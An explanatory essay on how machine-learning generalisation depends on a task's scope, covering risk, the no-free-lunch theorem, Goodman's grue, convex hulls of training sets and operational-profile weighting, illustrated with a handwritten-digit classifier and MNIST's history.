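# Defining generalisation by a model's task scope, and dividing its inputs into in-distribution and out-of-distribution regions

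## What are a model's inputs, its task and its scope?

In machine learning, generalisation usually means a trained model's performance on inputs absent from its training data. Most claims that a model works are claims about generalisation, because a program that handled only its training examples would be of little use. But this definition does not specify which new inputs count. For example, a program for reading handwritten digits will also return a digit for a photograph of a dog, and the definition leaves unclear whether that answer is a failure to generalise or irrelevant to generalisation.

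In *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021) define generalisation only over inputs related to a model's scope, meaning the kind of image that people intend to use it on. They count every other input as out-of-distribution, a term with several other meanings in the field. Their proposal relies on a few ideas from mathematics and statistics, starting with the definition of a classifier.

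### A function that answers everywhere

A classifier $f$ is a function that assigns each input exactly one class from a fixed list. Its domain, $\Omega$, is the set of all inputs it accepts. For an image classifier, the file format alone determines the domain, which contains every image with the right number of pixels, whatever the image shows.

Take as a running example a classifier for handwritten digits whose inputs are greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels and whose outputs are the digits 0 to 9. People built it to read digits. It accepts a handwritten letter Q just as readily, or a chest X-ray shrunk to size, or a square of static, because each of these is also a grid of 10,000 numbers. Yousefzadeh and Mollick use much the same example. They treat each pixel as a coordinate running from 0 to 1, so that the domain becomes a cube with one dimension per pixel. (They print 1,000 dimensions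 for images of this size, evidently a slip for 10,000.)

Unless its designers add a way to refuse, the model cannot leave an answer blank. Its last step turns the input into a list of scores, one per class, and the class with the largest score is the output. Many networks first pass the scores through a function called softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales them to sum to one. One of the ten scores will be the largest whether the input shows a seven or a ribcage. The model therefore divides the whole cube into regions, one or more for each digit, and the boundaries between them extend far from any training example. According to Yousefzadeh and Mollick, this is why a model trained to recognise everyday objects can label a radiology image a truck with 100% confidence. The image lies far from any boundary, which is enough to produce a high score.

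### How many inputs there are

A pixel in an ordinary greyscale file takes one of 256 levels of brightness. With 10,000 pixels, the running example has

$$|\Omega| = 256^{10{,}000} \approx 10^{24{,}082}$$

possible inputs. For comparison, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, put the number of atoms in the universe at about $10^{78}$. A camera that had taken a billion pictures a second since the Big Bang would have fewer than $10^{27}$ to show for it. Smaller images do not help much. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits in machine learning research, has images of only 28 by 28 pixels, and that still makes $256^{784}$, or about $10^{1{,}888}$, possible inputs. Nobody can check a classifier by running it on its whole domain.

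Almost all of these images are visual noise, so choosing each pixel's value at random from the 256 options will almost always produce static. Images of digits make up a tiny fraction of the domain. The *Fundamentals of ML* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python* explains that they are not scattered through it at random: a small change to an image of a digit leaves it recognisable, and a chain of small changes leads from one digit to another through images that still look like digits. Lin and colleagues claim more broadly that the data people care about, such as natural images, sounds and text, come from an exponentially tiny fraction of what is possible, and they attribute this to the laws of physics.

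The corner is a tiny proportion of all possible inputs, but it still contains an enormous number of them. Changing any subset of the pixels in a clear scan of a seven by one brightness level out of 256 makes a difference too faint to see. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ such subsets, so this one scan has more than $10^{3{,}010}$ near-copies, all different inputs and all sevens. No one could list the right answer for every input in a table, so anyone who wants a digit classifier has to describe what it should do and supply some examples.

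### Training sets, test sets and distributions

Each example pairs an image with its right answer, or label. Engineers adjust the numbers inside the model until its outputs agree with the labels on one collection of pairs, the training set. They then score the model on the test set, a collection they kept out of training. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Engineers often use a third collection, the validation set, to choose between designs, because each choice based on a set of images leaks a little information about those images into the model, and they want to keep the test set free of such leaks.

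MNIST shows that the way people split data into training and test sets matters. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructs its history. The American standards agency NIST had released a training set of digits written by 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a test set written by 500 high-school students, whose writing was substantially harder to read. A model trained on the employees' digits and tested on the students' would face a different kind of writing in the test. MNIST's makers wanted the two sets to be alike, so they put digits from 250 students in each and filled the rest with employees' digits. Each set had 60,000 images, but they cut the test set to 10,000 before publishing it.

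The makers of MNIST were trying to equalise what statisticians call a probability distribution. A distribution $P$ over labelled images gives every possible pair of image and label a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. It represents the process that produces the data, which here means picking a writer, asking for a digit and scanning the page. The support of the distribution is the set of images with a probability above zero, which are the ones the process can produce. Two distributions with the same support can still differ in how probable each image is. For example, clerks and students might both write sevens that look like ones, but the students might do it five times as often.

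$P$ can only be estimated from examples drawn from it. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) makes a rough estimate by dividing a 28-by-28 image into 16 square blocks and treating each block as either dark or bright, which reduces the domain to $2^{16}$, or 65,536, patterns. The estimated probability of a pattern is the share of training images that match it. A pattern that no training image matches gets a probability of zero, though it may be missing only because the training set was too small. A sample is therefore weak evidence about where a distribution's support ends.

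Most generalisation theory assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. This is usually called the IID assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed" (*Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*).

### Expected error and the generalisation gap

With a distribution in hand, "how good is the model?" becomes a precise question. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ sets the cost of the output $f(x)$ when the label is $y$. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error of the model, also called its risk, is

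$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big].$$

In words, it is the average loss over an endless supply of fresh examples from $P$. With the simple loss it is the probability that the model gets the next image wrong. Since $P$ is unknown, nobody can calculate $R(f)$ directly. What anyone can calculate is the average loss on a finite set $S$ of $n$ examples:

$$\hat{R}_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

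This is the average loss over a set of examples. It is called the training error when computed on the training set and the test error when computed on the test set.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the generalisation gap as the risk minus the training error. Because the risk is out of reach, the test error takes its place:

$$R(f) - \hat{R}_{\text{train}}(f) \;\approx\; \hat{R}_{\text{test}}(f) - \hat{R}_{\text{train}}(f).$$

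Suppose the digit classifier gets 60 of 60,000 training images wrong (0.1%) and 100 of 10,000 test images wrong (1%). The gap is 0.9 percentage points.

A model with a small gap can still be bad. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives the example of a predictor that outputs 0 for everything. If the ten digits are equally common, it is wrong on 90% of the training set and 90% of new images, so it is useless even though its gap is zero. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes the opposite case, a lookup table that stores every training example with its label and returns a default value, say 0, for anything else. Its training error is zero, but a new scan will practically never match a stored one pixel for pixel, so its error on new images and its gap are both about 90%. Both models have the same risk. People who say that a model "generalises well" normally mean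 that its risk is low, which cannot be determined from the gap alone.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions for trusting a test error as an estimate of the risk: the test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. For example, with 10,000 test images and an error rate near 1%, the usual 95% margin of error is 0.2 percentage points either way.

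Independence is harder to maintain, since researchers had been choosing designs by their scores on the same 10,000 MNIST test images for twenty-five years. Yadav and Bottou measured the effect of this reuse by reconstructing the 50,000 test digits that MNIST's makers had left out. LeNet5, a network design from the 1990s, had an error of 0.82% on the usual test images and 1.08% on the recovered ones. Other methods also did slightly worse on the recovered digits, but the ranking of methods broadly held, so the effect of reuse seems mild.

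The condition about a single distribution matters most for scope, because risk is defined over $P$, so the same $f$ has a different risk under a different $P$. For example, the first 5,001 images in MNIST's test set come from students and the other 4,999 from clerks, and Yadav and Bottou report that the clerks' very clean images contribute little to the total error. If nearly all of LeNet5's 82 or so mistakes are on the students' images, then its error rate is close to 1.6% on students, twice the published figure, and close to zero on clerks. Each of these error rates depends on the population of writers as well as on the network.

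### Unseen data of what kind?

*Deep Learning with Python* defines generalisation in the ordinary sense, as performance on data the model has never seen before. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* uses a stricter definition, performance on new examples from the same distribution. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) sorts the literature into six kinds of generalisation. The first is to new samples from the same population, and later kinds include, in order, generalisation to new populations, new settings (such as cartoons instead of photographs) and new tasks.

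Four unseen images show how much this leaves open for the digit classifier: a seven written by a clerk who is not in the training set, a seven painted on a garden gate, a letter Q, and a chest X-ray. The strict statistical definition covers the clerk's seven. It gives no guarantee for the gate, because a process that asks clerks and students for digits and scans the pages would hardly ever produce such a picture. Most people would still want the answer 7 for the gate and would call any other answer a mistake, whereas no digit is right for the X-ray. Both images are unseen and improbable under $P$, so neither property distinguishes them.

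Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) come closer in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, where they say that a model generalises well if the rules found in training apply to "new test situations we are interested in". The phrase "we are interested in" makes the definition depend on somebody's purpose, which we can make explicit with two terms.

A model's **task** is the set of inputs people intend it to handle, together with the right answer for each. The symbol $t(x)$ stands for the right answer to input $x$, so for the seven on the gate, $t(x) = 7$, whatever $f(x)$ is.

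The model's **scope**, $\kappa$, is the kind of input its task covers, such as images of a single handwritten digit. Inputs of that kind are in scope, and all other inputs in the domain are out of scope.

"Scope" and "domain" have other uses in the literature. Rohlfs reserves "scope" for applications that need semantic understanding, and Mucsányi and colleagues use "domain" for the source of a dataset. Here, "domain" means every input the model can accept.

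A one-line statement of a task often contains its scope. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the MNIST problem roughly like this: given a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, identify which digit it is. The part after "given" states the scope and the part after "identify" fixes $t$. Neither part mentions Census employees, high-school students or how often each digit turns up. Those are facts about the dataset, which is only a set of examples of the task. *Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) gives the example of a collection of giraffe pictures, each with an accurate caption. Every pair is a correct example of describing an image, but the collection as a whole represents the much narrower task of describing images of giraffes. Similarly, the best current methods on MNIST reach about 99.87% accuracy on digits from two groups of American writers, all scanned, centred and scaled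 in the same way, but the task as stated also includes the seven on the gate.

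## Why does generalisation need a task to be defined?

Defining generalisation requires a task because the task specifies the right answer for every input it covers, including inputs outside the training set. Training examples alone don't determine those answers, since any set of examples short of the whole domain fits several continuations, and a model that is correct under one of them is wrong under another.

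### Eight bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with a classifier that predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no features: whether the bowl is hot, whether its colour is bright and whether it smells. There are only $2^3 = 8$ possible inputs. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the input 110 is a hot, bright bowl with no smell.

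Suppose somebody has tasted six of the eight and labelled each one 1 (tasty) or 0 (not tasty). In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's version, all six get the same label, but a mix of labels makes the possible patterns easier to see.

| Hot, bright, smelly | Known label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
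| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | unknown | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | unknown | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only four complete labellings, columns A to D, agree with the six known labels. Under A, oatmeal is tasty if it is hot. Under B, it must also be dull. Under C, hot oatmeal is tasty unless it is both bright and smelly, and under D, unless it is both bright and odourless.

A classifier that predicts 1 for both of the remaining bowls gets both right under A, neither under B, and one under each of C and D, for a total of four correct answers out of eight. Any other pair of predictions also gets four, because each of the two bowls has the label 1 in two columns and 0 in the other two. Tasting a seventh bowl would not help with the eighth. If 110 turns out to be tasty, A and C remain, and they give 111 different labels.

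Now suppose we know that taste depends only on the first bit, the temperature. Of the 256 ways to label eight bowls, only four have this property: all tasty, none tasty, tasty if hot, and tasty if cold. The labels of 000 and 100 rule out all but "tasty if hot", so 110 and 111 must both be tasty. Two examples are now enough to determine all eight labels, whereas without knowing that only temperature matters, seven examples would not determine the eighth.

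The six labels could not have established that knowledge, because they fit B just as well. Different labels could have refuted it, for example if 010 had been tasty and 000 had not.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the labellings that fit the training examples for a problem of any size. With $n$ possible inputs, $k$ possible labels and $m$ labelled examples, there are $k^{n-m}$ such labellings. For any input outside the training set, each label appears in an equal share of them, $k^{n-m-1}$. In the digit classifier, if one pixel in a training image of a seven is brightened by one level, the new image is labelled a seven in only a tenth of the labellings that fit the training set.

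### The no-free-lunch theorem

The best-known general result of this kind comes from *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996), which compares learning algorithms by their error on inputs outside the training set. Roughly, Wolpert proved that for any two algorithms, there are "as many" possible targets (true relations between inputs and labels) on which the first does better as targets on which the second does better.

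In the simplest case, where each input has one true label, we can write the result as an average. Let $A$ be any learning algorithm, and let the training set leave out at least one input. Then

$$\frac{1}{k^n}\sum_{t}\text{error of } A \text{ on unseen inputs when } t \text{ is true} \;=\; 1-\frac{1}{k},$$

where the sum runs over all $k^n$ labellings $t$. The average error is 50% with two labels and 90% with ten, the same as for random guessing. The proof is the oatmeal table on a larger scale: group together the labellings that agree on the training set, and within each group every unseen input has each label equally often.

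Cross-validation picks the learning method that scores best on validation data, and anti-cross-validation picks the one that scores worst. According to the theorem, the two perform equally well on average.

The no free lunch theorem depends on giving every labelling the same weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects that this makes training data irrelevant by assumption. If all sequences of sky colours are equally likely, then after 1,000 years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow is just as likely as a blue one. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it.

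In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results about other distributions. He does not claim that the world is uniform. To the objection that it isn't, he replies that non-uniformity alone does not favour any particular algorithm, since some non-uniform distributions favour cross-validation and others favour anti-cross-validation. Someone who prefers one algorithm has to argue for a distribution that suits it.

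Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert needs to justify weighting all problems equally and has not done so. They also find it unclear what a probability distribution over all possible learning problems would describe. They do accept that any algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This weaker conclusion does not require averaging over problems.

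They then point out that many standard methods take a second input, a **model** in the statistician's sense, meaning a set of candidate classifiers that the user supplies. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, takes a training set and a set of classifiers $F$ and returns the member of $F$ with the fewest training errors. If $F$ is finite and the $n$ training examples are independent draws from one distribution, then on average the risk of the returned classifier exceeds the lowest risk in $F$ by at most

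$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |F|}{2n}}.$$

With a million candidates and 60,000 examples, this is about 1.1 percentage points. The opposite method, which returns the classifier with the most training errors, comes equally close to the worst member of $F$. So there is a good reason to prefer the first method, but it depends on $F$. If $F$ contains only the four temperature rules and the truth is column B, the best rule in $F$ is still wrong on two of the eight bowls. The guarantee does not contradict Wolpert's theorem, because when the guarantee is tight, even the best classifier in $F$ does little better than guessing on average over all labellings.

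I find this reading of the theorem more useful because it shows where the assumption enters. Somebody has to choose $F$, and the result is only as well justified as that choice. Experience with earlier problems cannot ultimately justify it. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to whole problems. Even if we knew the complete labelling of every problem met so far, every possible labelling of the next problem would still be consistent with that record.

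### Grue

Some continuations seem more sensible than others. For example, "tasty if hot" seems a better guess than "tasty if hot, unless bright and odourless", but the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how hard it is to explain why.

An object is **grue** if it is green and someone observes it before some future date, say 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and no one observes it before that date. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence for "all emeralds are green" is equally evidence for "all emeralds are grue". But an emerald first dug up in 2100 should be green according to the first generalisation and blue according to the second.

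Goodman answered the objection that the definition of "grue" mentions a date by defining a partner term, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would need to mention a date to define "green". They would say that an object is green if it is grue and someone observes it before 2100, or if it is bleen and no one does.

David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies expecting past patterns to continue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald read Goodman as raising a separate problem. Even if we were guaranteed that patterns continue, we would not know which pattern to extend, because past observations always fit more than one.

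In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it takes every number to itself, so that 0 goes to 0. But the function $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, taking the remainder after division by 19, fits the same three observations and takes 0 to 9. The first function looks simpler, though Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the length of a description depends on the language, and that changing the language can reverse which description is shorter. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no measure of simplicity is absolute. They propose that a learner should favour short programs, with length measured relative to the information the learner already has.

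Preferring simple rules may be a good policy for guessing, but it doesn't determine what would make a guess right. Once someone has asked what colour emeralds are, observation will eventually settle the answer, but for many classifiers it will not. In parts of Europe, people write the digit 1 with a long upstroke, so that it resembles an American 7. A classifier's job might be to report the digit the writer meant, or the digit an American clerk would read. These two jobs have nearly the same answers on the American handwriting in MNIST, so the training set cannot show which one the classifier is supposed to do, but the answers differ for a European 1. Measures of simplicity cannot settle which job is the right one, because that depends on what the users want the classifier for.

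### Networks that learned random labels

Engineers do not choose among continuations at random, and large neural networks trained on real photographs do well on new ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed experimentally how little of that success comes from fitting the training set. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as trucks and frogs. They replaced the labels with random classes and trained five networks on the relabelled photographs.

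The networks learned between 99.3% and 100% of the random labels in the training set. On test images they scored between 9.8% and 10.6%, which is what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels, and without any of the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation, the same five networks reached 100% on the training set and between 50.5% and 85.8% on the test set. Zhang and colleagues also tried random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, and one network still learned 95.2% of the labels.

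At the time, the usual explanation for small generalisation gaps was that a network had too little capacity to fit arbitrary data, so a good fit was evidence of a real pattern. This explanation does not apply to networks that can fit random labels. Since then, the most popular explanation has been that training favours simple functions among the many that fit the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn reviewed these accounts in August 2026 and found no theorem connecting an individual model's simplicity to its accuracy on new data. In their view, the explanation assumes without argument that simpler models are better.

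The true-label half of the experiment shows underdetermination in practice, because five networks agree with every training label but their scores on new images differ by up to 35 percentage points. The random-label half comes close to the condition in Wolpert's theorem, because labels picked at random amount to one draw from the uniform distribution over labellings. The networks learned all the random labels they were given, but those labels don't determine a correct answer for a new photograph, so the 10% score is hardly a failure to generalise.

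### Two jobs

A task defines the right answers and which inputs are in scope. Whether a model generalises depends on both, and either can change while the other stays the same.

In the oatmeal example, a classifier could get the six known bowls right, predict 1 for 110 and predict 0 for 111. The table shows how its accuracy on unseen bowls depends on which labelling is correct and which bowls it is meant to classify.

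| Right answers | All bowls | Odourless bowls only | Smelly bowls only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The classifier and its training data are the same in all twelve cells. If A is correct, the classifier generalises perfectly for a kitchen that serves only odourless oatmeal and fails completely for one that serves only smelly oatmeal.

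Real datasets also don't determine the task. We could train a model on the images in MNIST to name the digit, to report whether it is odd or even, or to tell whether a clerk or a student wrote it. These three tasks have different right answers for the same images. We could also keep the question "which digit is it?" and change which inputs the task covers, for example by including or excluding digits painted on garden gates.

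A task has to specify both its inputs and their right labels, because neither determines the other. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain in an appendix, Wolpert's original theorem averages uniformly over the labels only. It holds for every distribution of inputs, so knowing exactly which inputs will turn up, and how often, does not help determine the right labels for unseen inputs. Conversely, a rule for naming digits gives no right answer for a letter Q or a chest X-ray, so it cannot by itself define an error rate over the whole domain. In their definition of generalisation, Yousefzadeh and Mollick restrict the inputs and take the right labels for granted.

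### Is a probability distribution enough?

A statistician could object that none of this requires a separate notion of a task. In Zhao (2026), *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, a supervised learning problem begins with a distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, together with a loss function and a set of candidate models. The standard definition of risk likewise uses a distribution $P$ and never mentions a task. And $P$ splits into two factors:

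$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

The first factor is the probability of each input, and the second is the probability of each label given the input. So the distribution already specifies both the inputs and their labels. It also specifies how often each input occurs, which a task does not.

The objection is mathematically correct. Once someone has specified $P$, a model's risk is a definite number, and a claim about that number needs no further statement of purpose. But choosing $P$ still involves choosing the task. $P$ might represent the process that produced MNIST, in which case garden gates have almost no effect on the risk, or it might represent the digits that a delivery company's cameras will capture. The 60,000 training images do not determine which distribution is relevant. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge in a footnote that turning a real problem into a formal one, including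 choosing the possible inputs and labels, is a modelling step that can introduce bias.

A task can also define the correct label for an input that has zero probability under the distribution. If $P(x) = 0$ for the painted seven, then $P(y \mid x)$ is $0/0$, so $P$ doesn't determine a label for that image. For people who want house numbers read, the correct label is still 7.

Even where $P$ supplies a label, the label may be wrong. Suppose the person who labelled the images mistook every seven with a crossbar for a 4. Then $P$ gives crossed sevens the label 4 with probability 1, and a model that outputs 4 for all of them achieves the lowest possible risk on those images. More test data from the same source would contain the same error, so the model would still appear correct. To call the labels mistaken, we have to compare them with the answers the classifier was supposed to give.

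## How does a scope divide the set of possible inputs?

A scope divides the inputs in the domain into those the task covers and all the others. Yousefzadeh and Mollick set this out in an appendix titled "What we talk about when we talk about generalization". They define generalisation only over the inputs the task covers, then split those inputs by where they lie relative to the training set.

### In scope and out of scope

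For the digit classifier, the scope $\kappa$ is "images of a single handwritten digit". The appendix divides the domain $\Omega$ like this:

$$\Omega^{\kappa} \cup \Omega^{\neg\kappa} = \Omega, \qquad \Omega^{\kappa} \cap \Omega^{\neg\kappa} = \emptyset.$$

$\Omega^{\kappa}$ contains the inputs in scope and $\Omega^{\neg\kappa}$ contains the rest. The first equation means that every possible image is in at least one of these sets, and the second means that no image is in both. Yousefzadeh and Mollick call the sets "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution", respectively, although their definition does not involve a probability distribution.

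They then define generalisation as the set of classifications that the model makes on inputs in scope:

$$\mathcal{G} = \{\, f(x) : x \in \Omega^{\kappa} \,\}.$$

The classifier will still return a digit for a chest X-ray, but under this definition that answer counts neither for nor against its generalisation.

### Inside and outside the convex hull

The second division depends on the training images. Their convex hull, $H$, is the set of all their weighted averages. If the training images are $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

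$$H = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i x_i \;:\; \alpha_i \ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i = 1 \Big\}.$$

The averaging works pixel by pixel. Each training image is in the hull, because it can have a weight of 1 while all the others have 0. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the hull as the smallest convex set that contains all the points, where "convex" means the straight line between any two members stays inside the set.

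Suppose there are three training images of two pixels each, with pixel values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their hull is the triangle with those three corners. The image (0.2, 0.3) is inside it, because it is the average of the three with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The image (0.7, 0.6) is outside, because it would need weights of 0.7 on the second training image and 0.6 on the third. These already add up to 1.3, and the weights must add up to 1.

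Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, gives two ways to check whether a real image is in the hull. One is to look for a flat boundary with the new image on one side and all the training images on the other, which exists only if the new image is outside the hull. In the two-pixel example, the line where the pixel values add up to 1.2 is such a boundary, but the line where they add up to 0.9 is not, because two of the training images are beyond it. The other way is to find the weights that bring the average of the training images as close as possible to the new image. If the remaining distance is zero, the image is in the hull. For (0.7, 0.6), the closest point in the triangle is (0.55, 0.45), about 0.21 away, so the image is outside.

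Yousefzadeh and Mollick call it interpolation when a model classifies an input inside the hull and extrapolation when it classifies one outside. Generalisation can include both:

$$\mathcal{G}_{IP} = \{ f(x) : x \in \Omega^{\kappa} \cap H \}, \qquad \mathcal{G}_{EP} = \{ f(x) : x \in \Omega^{\kappa} \setminus H \}, \qquad \mathcal{G} = \mathcal{G}_{IP} \cup \mathcal{G}_{EP}.$$

The subscripts stand for interpolation and extrapolation, and the backslash means "except those in". The two divisions cut across each other, which gives four kinds of input:

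| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the hull** | A blend of two nearly identical 3s | A grey blur of many different digits |
| **Outside the hull** | An ordinary new digit | A chest X-ray |

The blend is an equally weighted average of two training images of a 3 whose strokes almost coincide, and it looks like a 3 with slightly soft edges. The grey blur is an equally weighted average of all 60,000 training images. Both are weighted averages of training images, but the blur doesn't show a digit, so no answer from 0 to 9 is right for it. Yousefzadeh and Mollick allow for such cases when they say that parts of the hull may contain no training examples and may be unrelated to the model's scope.

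If the top left pixel is black in every training scan, it is black in every weighted average of them, so an image with a grey top left pixel, such as the chest X-ray, is outside the hull. An ordinary new digit is usually outside too, because a weighted average would have to match it at all 10,000 pixels, and a single stroke in an unusual place can prevent that. Yousefzadeh found that all of MNIST's test digits are outside the hull of the training digits.

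Yousefzadeh distinguishes moderate extrapolation, which stays within the scope of the training set, from extrapolation beyond that scope, and uses the word "extrapolation" only for the first. People expect a shoe classifier to recognise a shoe unlike any blend of the shoes it was trained on, but they don't expect it to find tumours in pictures of livers.

### A set of outputs is not a score

Appendix D describes generalisation as a model's ability to perform its task *accurately* on *unseen* data. The equation for $\mathcal{G}$ includes neither condition, and it collects outputs without comparing them to anything. *Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) restates the split into interpolation and extrapolation but doesn't add a score either.

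The omission matters more than it may seem. Suppose one digit classifier is always right and another always gives the next digit up, calling a 3 a 4 and a 9 a 0. If $f(x)$ is the predicted class, then $\mathcal{G}$ is the set $\{0, 1, \dots, 9\}$ for both of them, because a set lists each member once and doesn't record which input produced it. For the same reason, $\mathcal{G}_{IP}$ and $\mathcal{G}_{EP}$ can overlap, although Yousefzadeh and Mollick conclude that they can't. A 3 inside the hull and a 3 outside it can both produce the output 3. What doesn't overlap is the inputs. (In the appendix, the output is a list of scores, one per class, which makes coincidences rarer without excluding them.)

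Recording pairs $(x, f(x))$ instead of outputs alone solves this part of the problem. Computing accuracy also requires the correct answers, $t(x)$, and a way to combine the results for different inputs into one number.

One option is to require $f(x) = t(x)$ for every input in scope. This needs no weighting, but it is too strict to be useful, because a model that misreads one digit in a billion fails just as a model that misreads half of them does. Yousefzadeh notes that for any image a model classifies correctly, there are infinitely many that look the same and that it misclassifies.

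Another option is to count every input in scope equally, but this gives almost all the weight to strange images. If every pixel in a readable scan is at least ten brightness levels away from pure black and pure white, then $3^{10{,}000}$ images differ from it by at most one level at each pixel, and $21^{10{,}000}$ differ by at most ten. The second group is larger by a factor of $7^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{8{,}451}$. A little speckle doesn't stop anyone from reading a digit, so nearly all the images in scope are speckled, and the resulting accuracy would be almost useless for judging how a model performs on the scans people actually make.

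The better repair is a **weighting**, $Q$, which gives each in-scope input a share of the total according to how often people expect it in use. The shares add up to 1, and the accuracy of $f$ is the total share of the inputs it gets right:

$$\text{Acc}_{\kappa, Q}(f) = \sum_{x \in \Omega^{\kappa}} Q(x)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) = t(x)].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. To count only unseen inputs, we can leave the training inputs out of the sum and rescale the remaining shares. This changes almost nothing for scanned digits, because an exact copy of a training image practically never turns up. It would matter in the oatmeal example, where six of the eight possible bowls were training examples.

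Suppose the digit classifier is right on 99% of digits written in pen and 80% of digits written in chalk, and that both are in scope. If nine inputs in ten are in pen, its accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 97.1\%.$$

If half of them are in pen, it is

$$0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.80 = 89.5\%.$$

The model, the scope and the right answers are the same in both cases, but the error rate is more than three times as high in the second.

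Software reliability engineers have long used this kind of weighting, which they call an operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply it to neural networks in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*. They divide the inputs into small cells, estimate each cell's error rate and the probability that the next input falls there, multiply the two, and add up the results. This is the pen and chalk sum with more groups. In their worked example, each input is a point on a square, and they use 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. The same grid for the digit classifier would need $250^{10{,}000}$ cells, about $10^{23{,}979}$, so for images people have to use broader groups or samples.

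An ordinary test set is one such sample. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy on the test set estimates its accuracy in use only if the test set matches the operational profile. They add that people often collect similar numbers of training examples from every class, regardless of the proportions in use.

Changing the weighting can also reverse the ranking of two models. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) tested several classifiers trained on MNIST on 10,000 valid five-digit American ZIP codes, each assembled from NIST digits by a single writer. The most common digits in MNIST's test set are 1, 2, 7 and 9, but in these codes they are 0, 3, 4 and 5. A code counted as wrong if any of its digits was misread. Across the country, a convolutional neural network misread 3% of the codes, and a support vector machine, an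 older kind of classifier, misread 7%. The network's error rate was 11 percentage points lower than the support vector machine's in Puerto Rico, but five points higher in the region whose codes begin with 82.

With 10,000 codes spread over roughly a hundred regions, each region's figure is based on about a hundred codes, so a gap of five points may reflect only five envelopes. The regional pattern is still what one would expect if the two models tend to misread different digits, because codes from the same region share their first digits. Post offices in Wyoming and Puerto Rico could agree on the scope and still have good reasons to choose different models.

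### Does the training set fix the scope, or does the intended use?

Yousefzadeh and Mollick define scope in two ways. Their abstract defines it by the training data, while the end of Appendix D defines it as the type of images that people intend the model to classify. One sentence in the main text connects these definitions by stating that we intend to use a trained model only on images related to the scope of its training set, and if that were always true, the difference between them wouldn't matter.

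The history of the NIST digits shows how it can fail. According to Wagstaff, the Census Bureau asked NIST for help in the late 1980s because a machine that could read handwritten census forms would save a great deal of labour. But the training digits came only from the Bureau's own staff, and in a trial of 46 classifiers from 26 organisations, the high-school students' digits proved harder. (The students' writing was not the only reason, since NIST had also used a different method to cut their digits out of the forms.)

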